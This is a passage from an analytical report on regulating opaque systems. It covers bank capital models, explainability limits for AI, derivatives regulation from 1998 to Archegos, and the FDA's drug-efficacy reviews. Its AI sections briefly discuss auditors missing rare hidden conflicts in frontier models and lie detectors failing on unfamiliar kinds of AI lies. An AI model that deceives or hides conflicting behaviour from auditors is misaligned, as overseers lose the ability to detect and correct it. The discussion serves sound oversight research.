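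Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24.4 billion of that came from the quarter of loans the banks rated safest. The banks had estimated the average chance of default on those loans at 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Under the Basel formula, slightly lowering an estimate reduced required capital the most when the estimate was already low. Banks closer to their minimum capital also gave lower estimates for the same borrower.

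Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The bias was larger in loans that banks granted after the reform, and the estimates for existing loans did not drop when a portfolio moved to the new method. One possible reason for the larger bias is that loan officers stopped entering unfavourable impressions of a borrower, which a supervisor could hardly check. The study does not weigh the missing capital against possible benefits, such as the extra lending by the 45 banks.

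Supervisors had examined these models, which were slightly better than the unapproved ones at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. The problem lay in what bankers fed into the models, so understanding them more deeply would not have exposed it. Behn and colleagues found it by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower, using data the German central bank already held. A supervisor could have done the same without knowing how any of the models worked. The episode seems to illustrate the danger of letting a firm's own predictions set its obligations more than the danger of complex models in themselves.

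### Rules that do not depend on the model

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech given when Andrew Haldane was the Bank of England's director for financial stability, had already argued for taking banks' models out of much of the calculation. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of sight to the frisbee stays roughly constant. It can do this without knowing any physics, and Haldane and Madouros thought that regulators relied too much on complex calculations.

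Haldane and Madouros argue mainly that complex rules cope badly with uncertainty. A complex rule has many parameters that must be estimated from past data. When the record is short, the estimates reflect chance patterns in the data and predict the future badly. Haldane and Madouros estimated that a large bank's risk calculations could involve several million parameters, with perhaps 20 to 30 years of data behind a typical credit model. They cite a study of investment in which splitting money equally between assets beat the theoretically optimal method unless the investor had about 250 years of data. Complex rules also give banks more ways to get around them, and the Basel agreements grew from 30 pages in the first, in 1988, to 616 in the third, in 2010.

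Haldane and Madouros then checked which of two capital measures would have predicted the bank failures of the financial crisis. The Basel ratio weights each asset by its estimated risk, while the leverage ratio divides capital by total assets and ignores risk. Of about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 failed or needed government help. These banks' Basel ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

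Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, the result reversed, and the Basel ratio predicted failure better. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Small banks may be easier to model, so a more detailed rule works well for them. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, and they may have responded by buying riskier assets, whose extra risk the ratio does not measure. If the second explanation is right, simple rules can also encourage banks to take more risk. The flat categories of 1988 had a similar weakness, since a bank could hold the riskiest loans in each category without needing extra capital.

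They tried to separate the explanations by predicting failures among the small banks from limited data. When they fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to only 100 banks, it did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single indicator, the bank's holdings of cash and similar assets. So when data is scarce, a simpler model can predict better even if the banks themselves are simple, though this does not rule out that the leverage rule had also changed the banks' behaviour.

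According to the Bank of England, Haldane wanted regulators to be more sceptical of banks' internal models and to put the leverage ratio on an equal footing with the existing ratios. He did not propose abolishing risk-weighted capital. A leverage rule is simple in a different way from the simple models in the lending test. A bank can use any model it likes to choose its borrowers, but no prediction from that model can reduce the capital the rule requires. The bank still benefits from an accurate model, and the regulator can check the limit without understanding that model.

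### What the mathematics rules out

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) argues that some laws demand explanations that cannot exist. He treats an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. For a given model, κ(δ) is the length of the shortest explanation with an error of at most δ. If a law demands an explanation shorter than κ(δ) with no more than that error, no explanation can satisfy it.

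This is true almost by definition. How much it matters in practice depends on how large κ(δ) is for a real model, and no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A firm can prove that a short, accurate explanation exists by producing one, but it usually can't prove that none exists. A regulator shouldn't treat the theorem as an excuse for not looking for one.

Rao also proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. He concludes that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. But his proof concerns the worst error on any single input, and the minimum error it establishes does not grow as the model becomes more complex. The conclusion follows only if "negligible" means no mistakes on any input, and a law can tolerate an explanation that is occasionally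 wrong. For a lending model, one wrong answer among billions of possible applicants would satisfy the theorem, and few courts would object to it.

Complete explanations of models with many inputs are unwieldy. One way to describe a smooth function is to divide its inputs into a grid and record its output in each cell. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 cells, and the 518 variables in the lending test would need 10^518. This method is crude, though, and often uses far more cells than necessary. Real applicants occupy only a small part of the grid, and Rao shows that an explanation can be much shorter if it has to be accurate only where the data lie.

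The mathematics therefore shows that no one could comply with a duty to give a short account of a complex model that is right in every case. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output while remaining accurate. That reading seems too strict, since an explanation can be sufficient for a user without reproducing the whole model. His own framework allows explanations for a particular purpose or for inputs close to a particular case. Explaining one case is on average no harder than explaining every case, which matters for laws that entitle a rejected borrower to reasons. Incomplete explanations can also be useful, since five variables were enough to close the approval gap in the lending test.

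Rao's most useful advice is that a law should state, for each purpose, how simple an explanation must be and how much error it may contain. A vague duty to explain lets a firm offer a summary that is easy to read but mostly false.

### When nobody knows which conflict to look for

The proof that a targeted explainer is best assumes that the regulator knows what it disagrees with the firm about. In the lending tests, the five variables that best captured the group gap and the five that best captured recession risk shared no variables, although several in both sets concerned credit card use. If a regulator had prepared for one of these conflicts but faced the other, much of its explainer would have described the wrong part of the function.

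A general explainer can help with problems it wasn't designed to address. It cut the approval gap from 4.5 points to 0.9 and came close to the targeted explainer in the recession test. This can work when the conflict affects behaviour common enough to show up in an average. But suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one input in a million. If an error on any input counts for at most 1, ignoring those answers completely adds no more than a millionth to the explainer's average error. An explainer designed to minimise average error will therefore nearly always leave them out to make room for information that reduces the error more.

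General-purpose AI makes this problem much harder. A lender's motives are fairly plain, and the lender in the game chose its function on purpose, so a regulator could work out from its aims where to look. But nobody chose most of a frontier model's faults, and the developer may not know which of the model's behaviors conflict with the public interest or with the developer's own. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors had the same weakness in practice, as they struggled with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

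Requiring simple models is a poor alternative. The lender's five-variable model still explained about half as much of the variation in repayment as the complex one, but no five-variable regression can draft a contract or repair a computer program. Banning complex models would therefore effectively ban most uses of frontier models. By the logic of the game, banning a use is worthwhile only if the hidden conflict could do more harm than the use does good.

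Regulators can still learn from results. Once a complaint or an accident reveals a conflict, they can build an explainer or a test that targets it, and the next audit will be better. But this is too late for harms that a society cannot tolerate even once. Haldane and Madouros's reasoning is more useful there, because a regulator who cannot list the dangers needs limits that do not depend on the list. The regulator might, for example, bar a model from operating a power grid without a human who can override it. Such a limit would block some safe uses too, though an inspector enforcing it would only have to check what the model is connected to, which is far easier than finding out what it has learned.

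## Did derivatives escape regulators, and did later rules bring them back?

Regulators need legal authority to enforce even a limit that doesn't require them to understand the product. American regulators had some authority to regulate over-the-counter derivatives in the 1990s, but Congress removed most of it in 2000. After the 2008 financial crisis, in which these contracts played a disputed part, Congress passed a law to make the market visible to regulators. People can cite the years before 2008 to argue that governments will lose leverage over AI, or the years after to argue that later rules can restore it.

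### A swap, a credit default swap and a CDO

A swap is an agreement to exchange one stream of payments for another. *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (Born, 1998) describes a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate in exchange for the variable rate. Suppose the loan is $10 million and the fixed rate is 5%. If the market rate rises to 7%, the company owes its lender $700,000 a year, but the bank pays it $700,000 in return for $500,000, so its net cost stays at $500,000 whatever happens to rates.

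The $10 million, called the notional value, serves only to calculate the payments and never changes hands. Statistics on derivatives usually add up notional values, so they greatly overstate the money at stake.

The company could have protected itself on a futures exchange instead, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and takes on the risk that one of them won't pay. A private swap can match the exact size and dates of the company's loan, but the company then bears the risk that the bank fails.

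A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. An investor with a $10 million bond might pay a seller $100,000 a year. If the issuer defaults and the bond falls to $3 million, the seller pays the investor the $7 million difference. But the buyer does not have to own the bond. Schwarcz, in *Post-Crisis Derivatives Regulation* (2022), points out that a speculator could collect fees for guaranteeing a single $100,000 bond under ten contracts, and would owe $1 million if the bond became worthless.

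A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, turns a bundle of loans into investments with different levels of risk. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a bank with 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and the chance of default is 10%. The bank sells a senior share, which receives the first $80 million, and keeps a junior share, which receives the rest. The senior investors lose money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

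If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. If the true default rate is 15%, it rises to about 7%. (Arora and colleagues put it at about 0.1%, which seems to be a mistake.) Even then, the average loss would be only about $150,000 on $80 million, so the senior investors do not need to know much about the mortgages. But the calculation depends on the defaults being independent, and when house prices fall nationwide, many borrowers default together.

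The Cato Institute notes that a CDO made of mortgages is not strictly a derivative, because investors pay its full value at the start. A synthetic CDO, which bundles credit default swaps instead of loans, is built from derivatives.

### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

The bank that made the loans knows more about them than the investors do. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car. Suppose a good car is worth $1,000, one car in five is worthless, and buyers can't tell which. They will offer $800 at most. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the worthless ones remain on the market. In theory, a CDO solves this problem for loans. By keeping the junior share, which takes the first losses if the loans are bad, a bank shows that it believes they are good.

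Arora and colleagues show that this solution can fail when a bank sells many CDOs at once. In their model, the bank sorts its loans into classes, such as by region and credit score. It knows that some classes are lemons, meaning that all their loans will default. Loans in the other classes default half the time. The bank divides the loans among its CDOs, and each CDO pays out unless its defaults exceed a threshold some way above the average.

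For instance, a CDO with 400 good loans would have about 200 defaults, give or take about 10. If the threshold is 230, it will almost never fail. But if the bank replaces 60 of the good loans with lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 230, and the CDO fails about half the time. If the bank spread its lemons evenly, they would do little damage, because each CDO's safety margin would absorb its share. By concentrating them in a few CDOs, the bank can make those CDOs much worse and still sell them at the same price as the rest.

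All of this could happen in public. The buyers may know which class every loan belongs to and which CDO it went into, but they don't know which classes are the lemons. They would have to look for a group of classes that turns up suspiciously often in some group of CDOs. With 1,000 classes, 100 of them lemons, there are more than 10^139 groups to consider. A clever algorithm would not need to check every group, but computer scientists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find a well-hidden trap. Finding one is an example of the planted dense subgraph problem, which some researchers have proposed as a basis for encryption. Setting the trap is easy but finding it appears to be very hard, much as two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

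A regulator with the same documents as the buyers would be no better at detecting the tampering. In some versions of the model, nobody can prove it even after the CDOs have failed. An honest bank also has no simple way to prove its innocence.

The regulator would still have some options, though. The buyers in this model don't have the bank's own list of bad classes, so a regulator could learn more by ordering the bank to hand over its internal assessments of its loans than from any analysis of the CDOs. The bank might falsify them, but it would have to deceive its own staff or involve them in the fraud. Arora and colleagues also show that, in their simple setting, derivatives can be designed to be tamper-proof. A regulator could insist on such designs, somewhat as drug regulators approve drugs.

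Nobody knows whether a bank ever set this kind of trap, and Arora and colleagues concede that historical data may not reveal it. The best-known allegation of rigging involved ordinary secrecy. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, accused Goldman Sachs of letting an investor who was betting against a CDO named Abacus help choose the mortgages behind it. The buyers lost almost $1 billion, and learning who had chosen the mortgages would have warned them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that financial institutions had bought mortgage securities they never examined, so the limits of computation made no difference to them.

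### Seventy-five questions

The political fight over derivatives began with simpler contracts. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures markets, exempted most swaps from nearly all its rules, though not from those against fraud and manipulation. A swap qualified only if it was not part of a standardised class of contracts, did not go through a clearing house and did not trade on a shared platform. These conditions kept swaps distinct from futures but also discouraged the arrangements that would have made the market easiest to observe.

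On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked the public whether the exemption still made sense. Its *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) contains 75 questions, including whether dealers should keep records, report their trades or hold a minimum amount of capital. The CFTC proposed no rules and promised that any restrictions it added would apply only to new contracts.

The agency knew very little about the market at the time. It required no records or reports from participants, though a few large securities firms voluntarily sent quarterly summaries that listed their 20 biggest exposures without naming the other parties. By an industry count, three common kinds of contract had a notional value of $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, and the CFTC estimated their market value at about $860 billion, or 3% of that. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, had found 360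 substantial losses among firms and public bodies that used derivatives. Of these, 58% involved concerns about how the dealers had sold the contracts.

Other officials had already opposed Born at a meeting in April, according to POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, which draws on documents released later. On the day the questions appeared, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt expressed "grave concerns" about them in a statement issued by the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998). A month later they proposed a law to temporarily bar the CFTC from making new rules on swaps. In separate testimony, the U.S. Treasury said it had negotiated compromise wording for the bill with industry participants.

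Their legal objection had some merit. *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* (1998) explains that the CFTC could regulate swaps broadly only if many of them were legally futures. But the agency could not exempt futures on certain securities from the requirement to trade on an exchange. If swaps on those securities were futures, they might be illegal, and a firm that had lost money on one could try to avoid paying. By asking how to regulate swaps, the agency therefore cast doubt on contracts firms had already signed.

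Summers also argued that the parties were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves, and that business was starting to move abroad. He cited a software company that was said to have chosen Britain. He also said that people who wanted more regulation "must bear the burden of demonstrating that need". This was difficult for the agency because it had no data and was asking whether it should collect some.

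In her testimony, Born quoted a remark Greenspan made on the day of the joint statement. He said the market would eventually be tested, and that nobody would know how vulnerable it was until then, because it had grown up in a period of great prosperity.

### From a hedge fund's failure to a new law

A test came within months, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. Its partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. According to *From bombs to boons* (Lockwood, 2020), the fund had $4.7 billion of its own capital, $125 billion of debt and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. Its models had not allowed for a Russian default on domestic bonds, which came in August 1998. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 banks to put up $3.6 billion to rescue it. Many of those banks did not know exactly how much they stood to lose if the fund failed.

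This seemed to support Born's case, but regulators mostly drew other conclusions. Greenspan told Congress that a fire sale need not concern a central bank if it only moved wealth between sophisticated investors and didn't harm the wider system. Bankers recommended that firms manage risk better. Born left office in June 1999, and her successor joined the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC in recommending that Congress exclude many swaps from the law the CFTC enforced.

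Congress did so in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, calls it the most significant change to that law in 25 years. Lockwood gives the vote as 377 to 4. The Act removed most over-the-counter derivatives from CFTC and SEC authority and settled the legal doubts that had worried Summers.

By 2008 the market's notional value had reached $683 trillion, roughly ten times the world's annual output. At the CFTC's old ratio of 3%, its market value would be about $20 trillion. The market had already expanded rapidly throughout the 1990s despite the legal uncertainty, so the Act did not start this growth. But under the Act, no American regulator could require reports on most of the trades as the market grew.

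### Lehman, AIG and the numbers nobody had

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, it was party to more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, according to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014). A month earlier, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's contracts created.

Other firms had also bought and sold credit default swaps on Lehman's debt, and now the sellers had to pay. Marketplace's *Lehman settles credit default mess* (2008) describes fears that as much as $400 billion in swaps would go bad. But according to Finextra's *DTCC closes out Lehman bankruptcy*, the swaps in the industry's central register totaled $72 billion when the payments fell due on 21 October, and the sellers owed the buyers only about $5.2 billion after netting.

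The difference between $72 billion and $5.2 billion came mainly from contracts that cancelled out. For example, a dealer that had sold $10 million of protection on Lehman to one client and bought $10 million from another would add $20 million to the gross total, but would receive as much as it paid when Lehman defaulted. Anyone who saw only the gross total would have greatly overestimated the danger.

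The register had existed since November 2006, according to Finextra's *DTCC completes Lehman Brothers credit event processing*. It belonged to the Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation, a company that settles trades for the financial industry. Some of the information that could have calmed the market was therefore already in one place, but no law required anyone to put it there or to publish the totals.

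Even perfect information about net positions would not have removed the danger, because contracts cancel out only if everyone pays. If the second client goes bankrupt, the dealer still owes the first client $10 million. The insurer AIG threatened to cause this kind of failure. It had sold protection on mortgage securities and bought little to offset it. The inquiry commission put this exposure at $79 billion and found that AIG's senior managers did not know its terms and risks. As the securities lost value, the contracts required AIG to hand over more and more collateral. Schwarcz attributes AIG's near failure to these demands, and the government rescued the company the day after Lehman's bankruptcy.

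So AIG's exposure was hidden even from the people in charge of AIG. This opacity was much simpler than the kind in the model by Arora and colleagues. Someone with the contracts could have added up what the company had guaranteed and read when it had to provide collateral, although estimating the eventual losses would have been harder.

Fleming and Sarkar report that, among Lehman's own trading partners, those whose trades had gone through a clearing house mostly got all their money back, while many with private contracts lost heavily. Large institutions needed several years just to terminate their contracts. Some of the damage came from Lehman's lack of preparation, since it hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before it filed. One estimate is that the abrupt filing cost Lehman $48 billion it was owed on derivatives, though another view is that it lost little in the end.

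How much derivatives contributed to the crisis remains disputed. The Cato Institute considers their role minor, with the important exception of AIG, which the government felt it had no choice but to save. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC after the crisis, told the inquiry that derivatives had "played a central role". The inquiry commission took a position between the two, finding that the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis and that derivatives magnified the losses.

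### How much was opacity, and how much was choice?

Opacity made the crisis worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* describes how uncertainty about other firms' losses made banks less willing to lend. The inquiry commission found that officials thought the financial system had spread its risks widely when it had concentrated them. But regulators lacked the power to demand information because Congress had taken that power away, not because of opacity.

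Regulators also noticed the danger. Lockwood traces their warnings to 1991, when Mary Schapiro, an SEC commissioner, said that traders who all protected themselves in the same way could suffer losses together. In 1992 Gerald Corrigan, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told bankers to take a very hard look at the risks. Some commentators called for a ban, or for moving all the contracts onto exchanges. One magazine article described how derivatives might turn a containable problem into a full financial crisis, much as they did 16 years later.

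Lockwood argues that regulators gradually came to see derivatives as a way of managing risk, and the firms that traded them as best able to control it. In 1993 the Group of Thirty, an influential financial body, published a study by market participants, who argued that the risks were ordinary and that firms should manage them with their own models and controls. A more critical report by the General Accounting Office in 1994 found that no comprehensive rules ensured good risk management, but it still gave firms' boards and managers the main responsibility. Officials blamed the 1995 collapse of the British bank Barings on a rogue trader, and the bankruptcy of Orange County, California, on a reckless treasurer. The industry responded to the failure of Long-Term Capital Management by making its models more elaborate. Banking supervisors similarly trusted German banks to calculate their own capital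 requirements.

Lockwood's evidence is mainly speeches, testimony and reports, and she accepts that these cannot show what officials privately believed. Some officials also had other reasons to change their minds. Corrigan was an executive at Goldman Sachs by the time he told Congress in 1994 that he could think of no sensible legislation. David Mullins, a Federal Reserve vice-chairman who had preferred self-regulation, later became a partner in Long-Term Capital Management. The inquiry commission gives more weight to the industry's lobbying and political donations. Faith in the models and pressure from the industry pushed regulators in the same direction, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

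The inquiry commission also rejected the idea that regulators were powerless, saying they had "ample power in many arenas". The SEC could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve could have set stricter standards for mortgages. Either measure would have reduced the damage when house prices fell, without requiring anyone to understand a synthetic CDO. On this evidence, governments gave up power over derivatives mainly by choice.

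Opacity did make that choice easier to defend, because the industry could present itself as the only party that understood its products. In one banker's account of a meeting with Corrigan, traders told him, "Jerry, Jerry baby, you don't understand the business." The lack of data had a similar effect. The CFTC could not show that the market was dangerous without reports, and its opponents saw no reason to require reports until there was evidence of danger. A regulator can face the same circular problem with any technology, even one that would be easy to understand if somebody disclosed the facts.

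The market's entrenchment also played a part. Schapiro said as early as 1991 that the market existed and was growing, and that trying to stop it would probably be counterproductive. By 1993 ordinary companies such as McDonald's and a trucking firm were using derivatives, and their executives told Congress so. The market could also move to London, which had legalised these contracts in 1986. All this made a ban unrealistic, but it was not a strong reason to reject record-keeping rules, which would have left McDonald's free to use the same contracts.

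Born's proposal probably would not have prevented the crisis. Her agency had only asked questions, many of them about fraud and sales practices, and it could not have stopped reckless mortgage lending. Regular reports might have shown that one insurer was guaranteeing a huge quantity of mortgage securities, but someone would still have had to recognize the danger and act on it.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

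In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over most over-the-counter derivatives. The European Union adopted similar rules. Firms now had to report every trade to a trade repository, a central database open to regulators, and some price and volume information had to be made public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012), the duty to report covers even trades exempt from the Act's other requirements. Gensler pointed out, in remarks quoted by A-Team Insight, that no one had been required to report swaps in autumn 2008.

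The Act also required the most common contracts to go through a clearing house. When two firms agree on a swap, the clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, so each firm deals only with the clearing house. A bank that had contracts with 50 other firms now has one net position, and the clearing house collects collateral against it. If the bank fails, the other firms don't have to work out who owes what to whom, because the clearing house owes them their money and holds collateral to help cover the loss. Companies that use swaps to protect an ordinary business, such as an airline worried about fuel prices, can opt out of clearing.

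Neither reporting nor clearing requires a regulator to understand how a bank values its contracts. A supervisor can see that a firm has sold far more protection than it has bought, without checking the firm's model of mortgage defaults. That would have helped with AIG, but it would not have exposed the kind of trap Arora and colleagues describe, which they show can stay hidden even if every transaction is public.

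Clearing has its own risks. Schwarcz objects that it concentrates risk in the clearing house, whose failure could harm everyone who uses it. The CFTC made the same point in 1998, suggesting that a clearing house might need closer oversight than any single firm. Demands for collateral can also force a firm to find a lot of cash when cash is hard to raise, as happened to AIG. Schwarcz would prefer to limit directly how much credit risk an important firm can take on through credit default swaps.

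The reports were hard to use at first. In 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, complained that his staff could not find the "London Whale" in the agency's data. The London Whale was a JPMorgan trader whose huge positions in credit derivatives had cost the bank about $6 billion the year before. Firms had filled in the reports in different ways, so computers could not easily combine them. For example, a large hedge fund listed under five spellings would appear as five smaller traders.

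Common codes were the main remedy. Regulators introduced a 20-character identifier for each firm so they could add up its trades with different dealers. Codes for individual trades and products followed more slowly, and the CFTC required a standard product code only from January 2024, more than 13 years after the Act passed.

### What Archegos could still hide

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 showed how much the reforms had missed. Archegos, a private firm that invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, had made very large bets on a few companies through total return swaps, in which a bank pays its client whatever a share gains, and the client pays the bank a fee and whatever the share loses. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so it appears as their owner instead of the client.

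Archegos held similar swaps with several banks, and each bank could see only its own. When the share prices fell, Archegos could not provide the collateral the banks demanded. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Archegos had also lied to the banks about its other positions, and a jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in 2024.

The Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over swaps on individual shares. The SEC was much slower to put its rules into effect. Firms did not have to start reporting swaps on individual shares until November 2021, more than a decade after the Act gave the SEC the authority to require it and eight months after Archegos collapsed.

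Reporting might have shown the SEC how large the positions were. It would probably not have warned the banks, because the public data do not name the traders. In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring investors with very large positions in such swaps to disclose them publicly, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Regulators now have far more information about derivatives than in 2008, but a bank still relies heavily on what its client chooses to tell it about trades with other banks.

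### Why the retrofit was possible, and what it cost

The crisis made stricter regulation politically possible. In 2000 almost nobody in Congress voted to keep the CFTC's authority, and one member later recalled that Congress had soundly defeated two earlier amendments to regulate the market. Ten years later a majority supported far stricter rules than any Born had raised. The contracts had not become easier to understand, but the public had seen the damage they could do. The inquiry commission reported that about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure and that another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their payments, though derivatives did not cause all of this harm.

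The structure of the market also helped. Anyone who wanted a swap normally had to deal with one of a few large banks, most of which were within reach of American regulators. These banks already held licences they needed to keep. The government could therefore require the dealers to report without having to find every customer. A dealer also could not easily escape by moving its contracts elsewhere, since most followed a standard agreement governed by English or New York law.

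That standard agreement existed because dealers had wanted contracts they could compare and enforce. The industry had also built its own register of credit default swaps before any law required one. Much of the market was more uniform than its reputation suggested. Before the crisis, the industry and its supporters had argued against regulation by saying that each contract was custom-made. Lockwood notes that the new rules instead reflected how many contracts were standard. An interest-rate swap has an amount, a fixed rate, a variable rate and a set of dates, so a form can record nearly everything that matters about it. Contracts with unusual terms are harder to clear, and a report on one may be little help in predicting how it will behave.

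The reforms left much of the industry's way of working in place. Lockwood (2017) argues in *The Construction of Financial Authority* that firms' risk models and accounting methods had become so embedded that regulators could not fundamentally change them without endangering a market they still considered useful. By 2011 the market was larger than before the crisis. The new law made it easier to see who owed what, and it put clearing houses and collateral behind the most common debts. But it did much less to reduce the world's dependence on derivatives, and it left the world with a few clearing houses that no government could allow to fail.

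## How did regulators gain control over drugs nobody could explain?

Congress went further with medicines than it did with derivatives. Since 1962, companies have had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. The FDA also applied this requirement to thousands of drugs already on sale. It never required anyone to know how a drug acted on the body.

### From listing ingredients to proving effects

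Until 1906, people could sell adulterated and mislabelled medicines throughout the United States without penalty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013). The Food and Drugs Act of that year dealt mainly with what medicines contained. If a medicine contained alcohol or certain dangerous or addictive drugs, its label had to state the amount, as the Heritage Foundation's *FDA Reform* explains. The Act did not cover advertising or require companies to do any testing.

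The Act also did little about false promises. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that its ban on false statements did not apply to claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only if they were both false and fraudulent, so the government had to prove that the seller intended to deceive as well as that the claim was untrue. In 1922 the government lost a case over a liniment advertised as a cure for tuberculosis, because a maker who believed in his product could not have intended to defraud anyone.

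In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent, without checking whether the mixture was poisonous. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required safety testing, and the FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Companies still did not need the FDA's agreement, and could sell a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days.

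That default mattered when an American company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. Meanwhile, in Europe and Australia, thousands of babies whose mothers had taken the drug were born with missing limbs or damaged organs. Kapczynski (2018) recounts in *Dangerous Times* that reformers used the near miss to argue that the country could not keep relying on the heroism of individual reviewers.

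Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in 1962. The amendments ended the automatic approval and required "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug had the effects its maker claimed. This was an odd response to thalidomide, because the drug was an effective sedative and a rule about effectiveness alone would not have kept it off the market. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug companies since 1959, largely over their prices, and the thalidomide scandal gave his stalled bill the support it needed.

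### Re-examining the drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Doctors were already prescribing these drugs and companies depended on the revenue, so controlling them was harder than screening new ones.

In July 1966 the FDA gave drug makers 60 days to defend their claims. In its order, reproduced in the National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*, the agency asked for each drug's formula and current labels, the five to ten most relevant publications, and any unpublished data relevant to the claims. It hired the Academy to judge the replies, and the Academy assembled 180 specialists into 30 panels, one or more for each main category of drug. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, the panels also searched the FDA's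 files and the medical literature, and ruled separately on each claim for a drug. They finished in 1969.

A panel could rate a claim as effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. It could also choose "effective, but" for claims it accepted with reservations, or "ineffective as a fixed combination" for products that mixed several drugs in one pill without good reason. The FDA then had to turn these ratings into legal decisions, a process called Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI).

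The panels reviewed about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses among them. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, quotes the FDA's count that by 1984 about 2,225 of the products had proved effective for at least one use. The other 1,175 or so, roughly a third, either had failed or were still undecided. A product that passed could still have lost several of its claims. The FDA's findings also covered identical or similar products, and it estimated that there were five of these on the market for every product it had approved. DESI therefore affected roughly 20,000 products.

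If a drug failed, the FDA announced that it planned to withdraw approval, and the maker could request a hearing. The manufacturer had to produce evidence that the drug worked, as the FDA (1996) noted in a later case, citing a 1973 Supreme Court decision. The government no longer had to prove a drug useless, as it had been required to do with the tuberculosis liniment. While a case was pending, the FDA treated a drug as misbranded if its maker repeated a claim the panels had doubted but did not disclose their rating, so doctors could learn of the doubts before the case ended.

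The best-known fight was over Panalba, a mixture of two antibiotics made by Upjohn. Upjohn sued when the FDA moved to take it off the market (Mintz, 1969, *FDA and Panalba*). A federal appeals court sided with the FDA in 1970 and held that a drug's commercial success was not substantial evidence that it worked. Popularity would have been a better defence if patients had depended on Panalba, but doctors could prescribe either antibiotic alone, so the main loss from the withdrawal was Upjohn's revenue. Many other drugs that failed the review were probably also widely used but not hard to replace.

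The last cases took decades. In 1971 the FDA classified Cyclospasmol, a drug for poor circulation, as possibly effective for most of its uses, and it was still publishing notices about the drug in 1996. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on certain hormone combinations dated 27 May 2026, in a case that began in 1976. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines.

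Drugs may stay on the market while their cases are open, which gives makers of doubtful products a reason to prolong the dispute. By Karst's 2016 count, slightly under 250 listed products were in open cases, and about 200 of those lacked full approval. The review also missed some old drugs, according to RAPS's *FDA Looks to Surge Approach to Complete DESI Review*. Still, the specialists judged most of the country's prescription drugs in only three years, and most of the legal decisions came within two decades. Hearings and appeals caused the long delays, not difficulty understanding the drugs.

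### What a trial can show without an explanation

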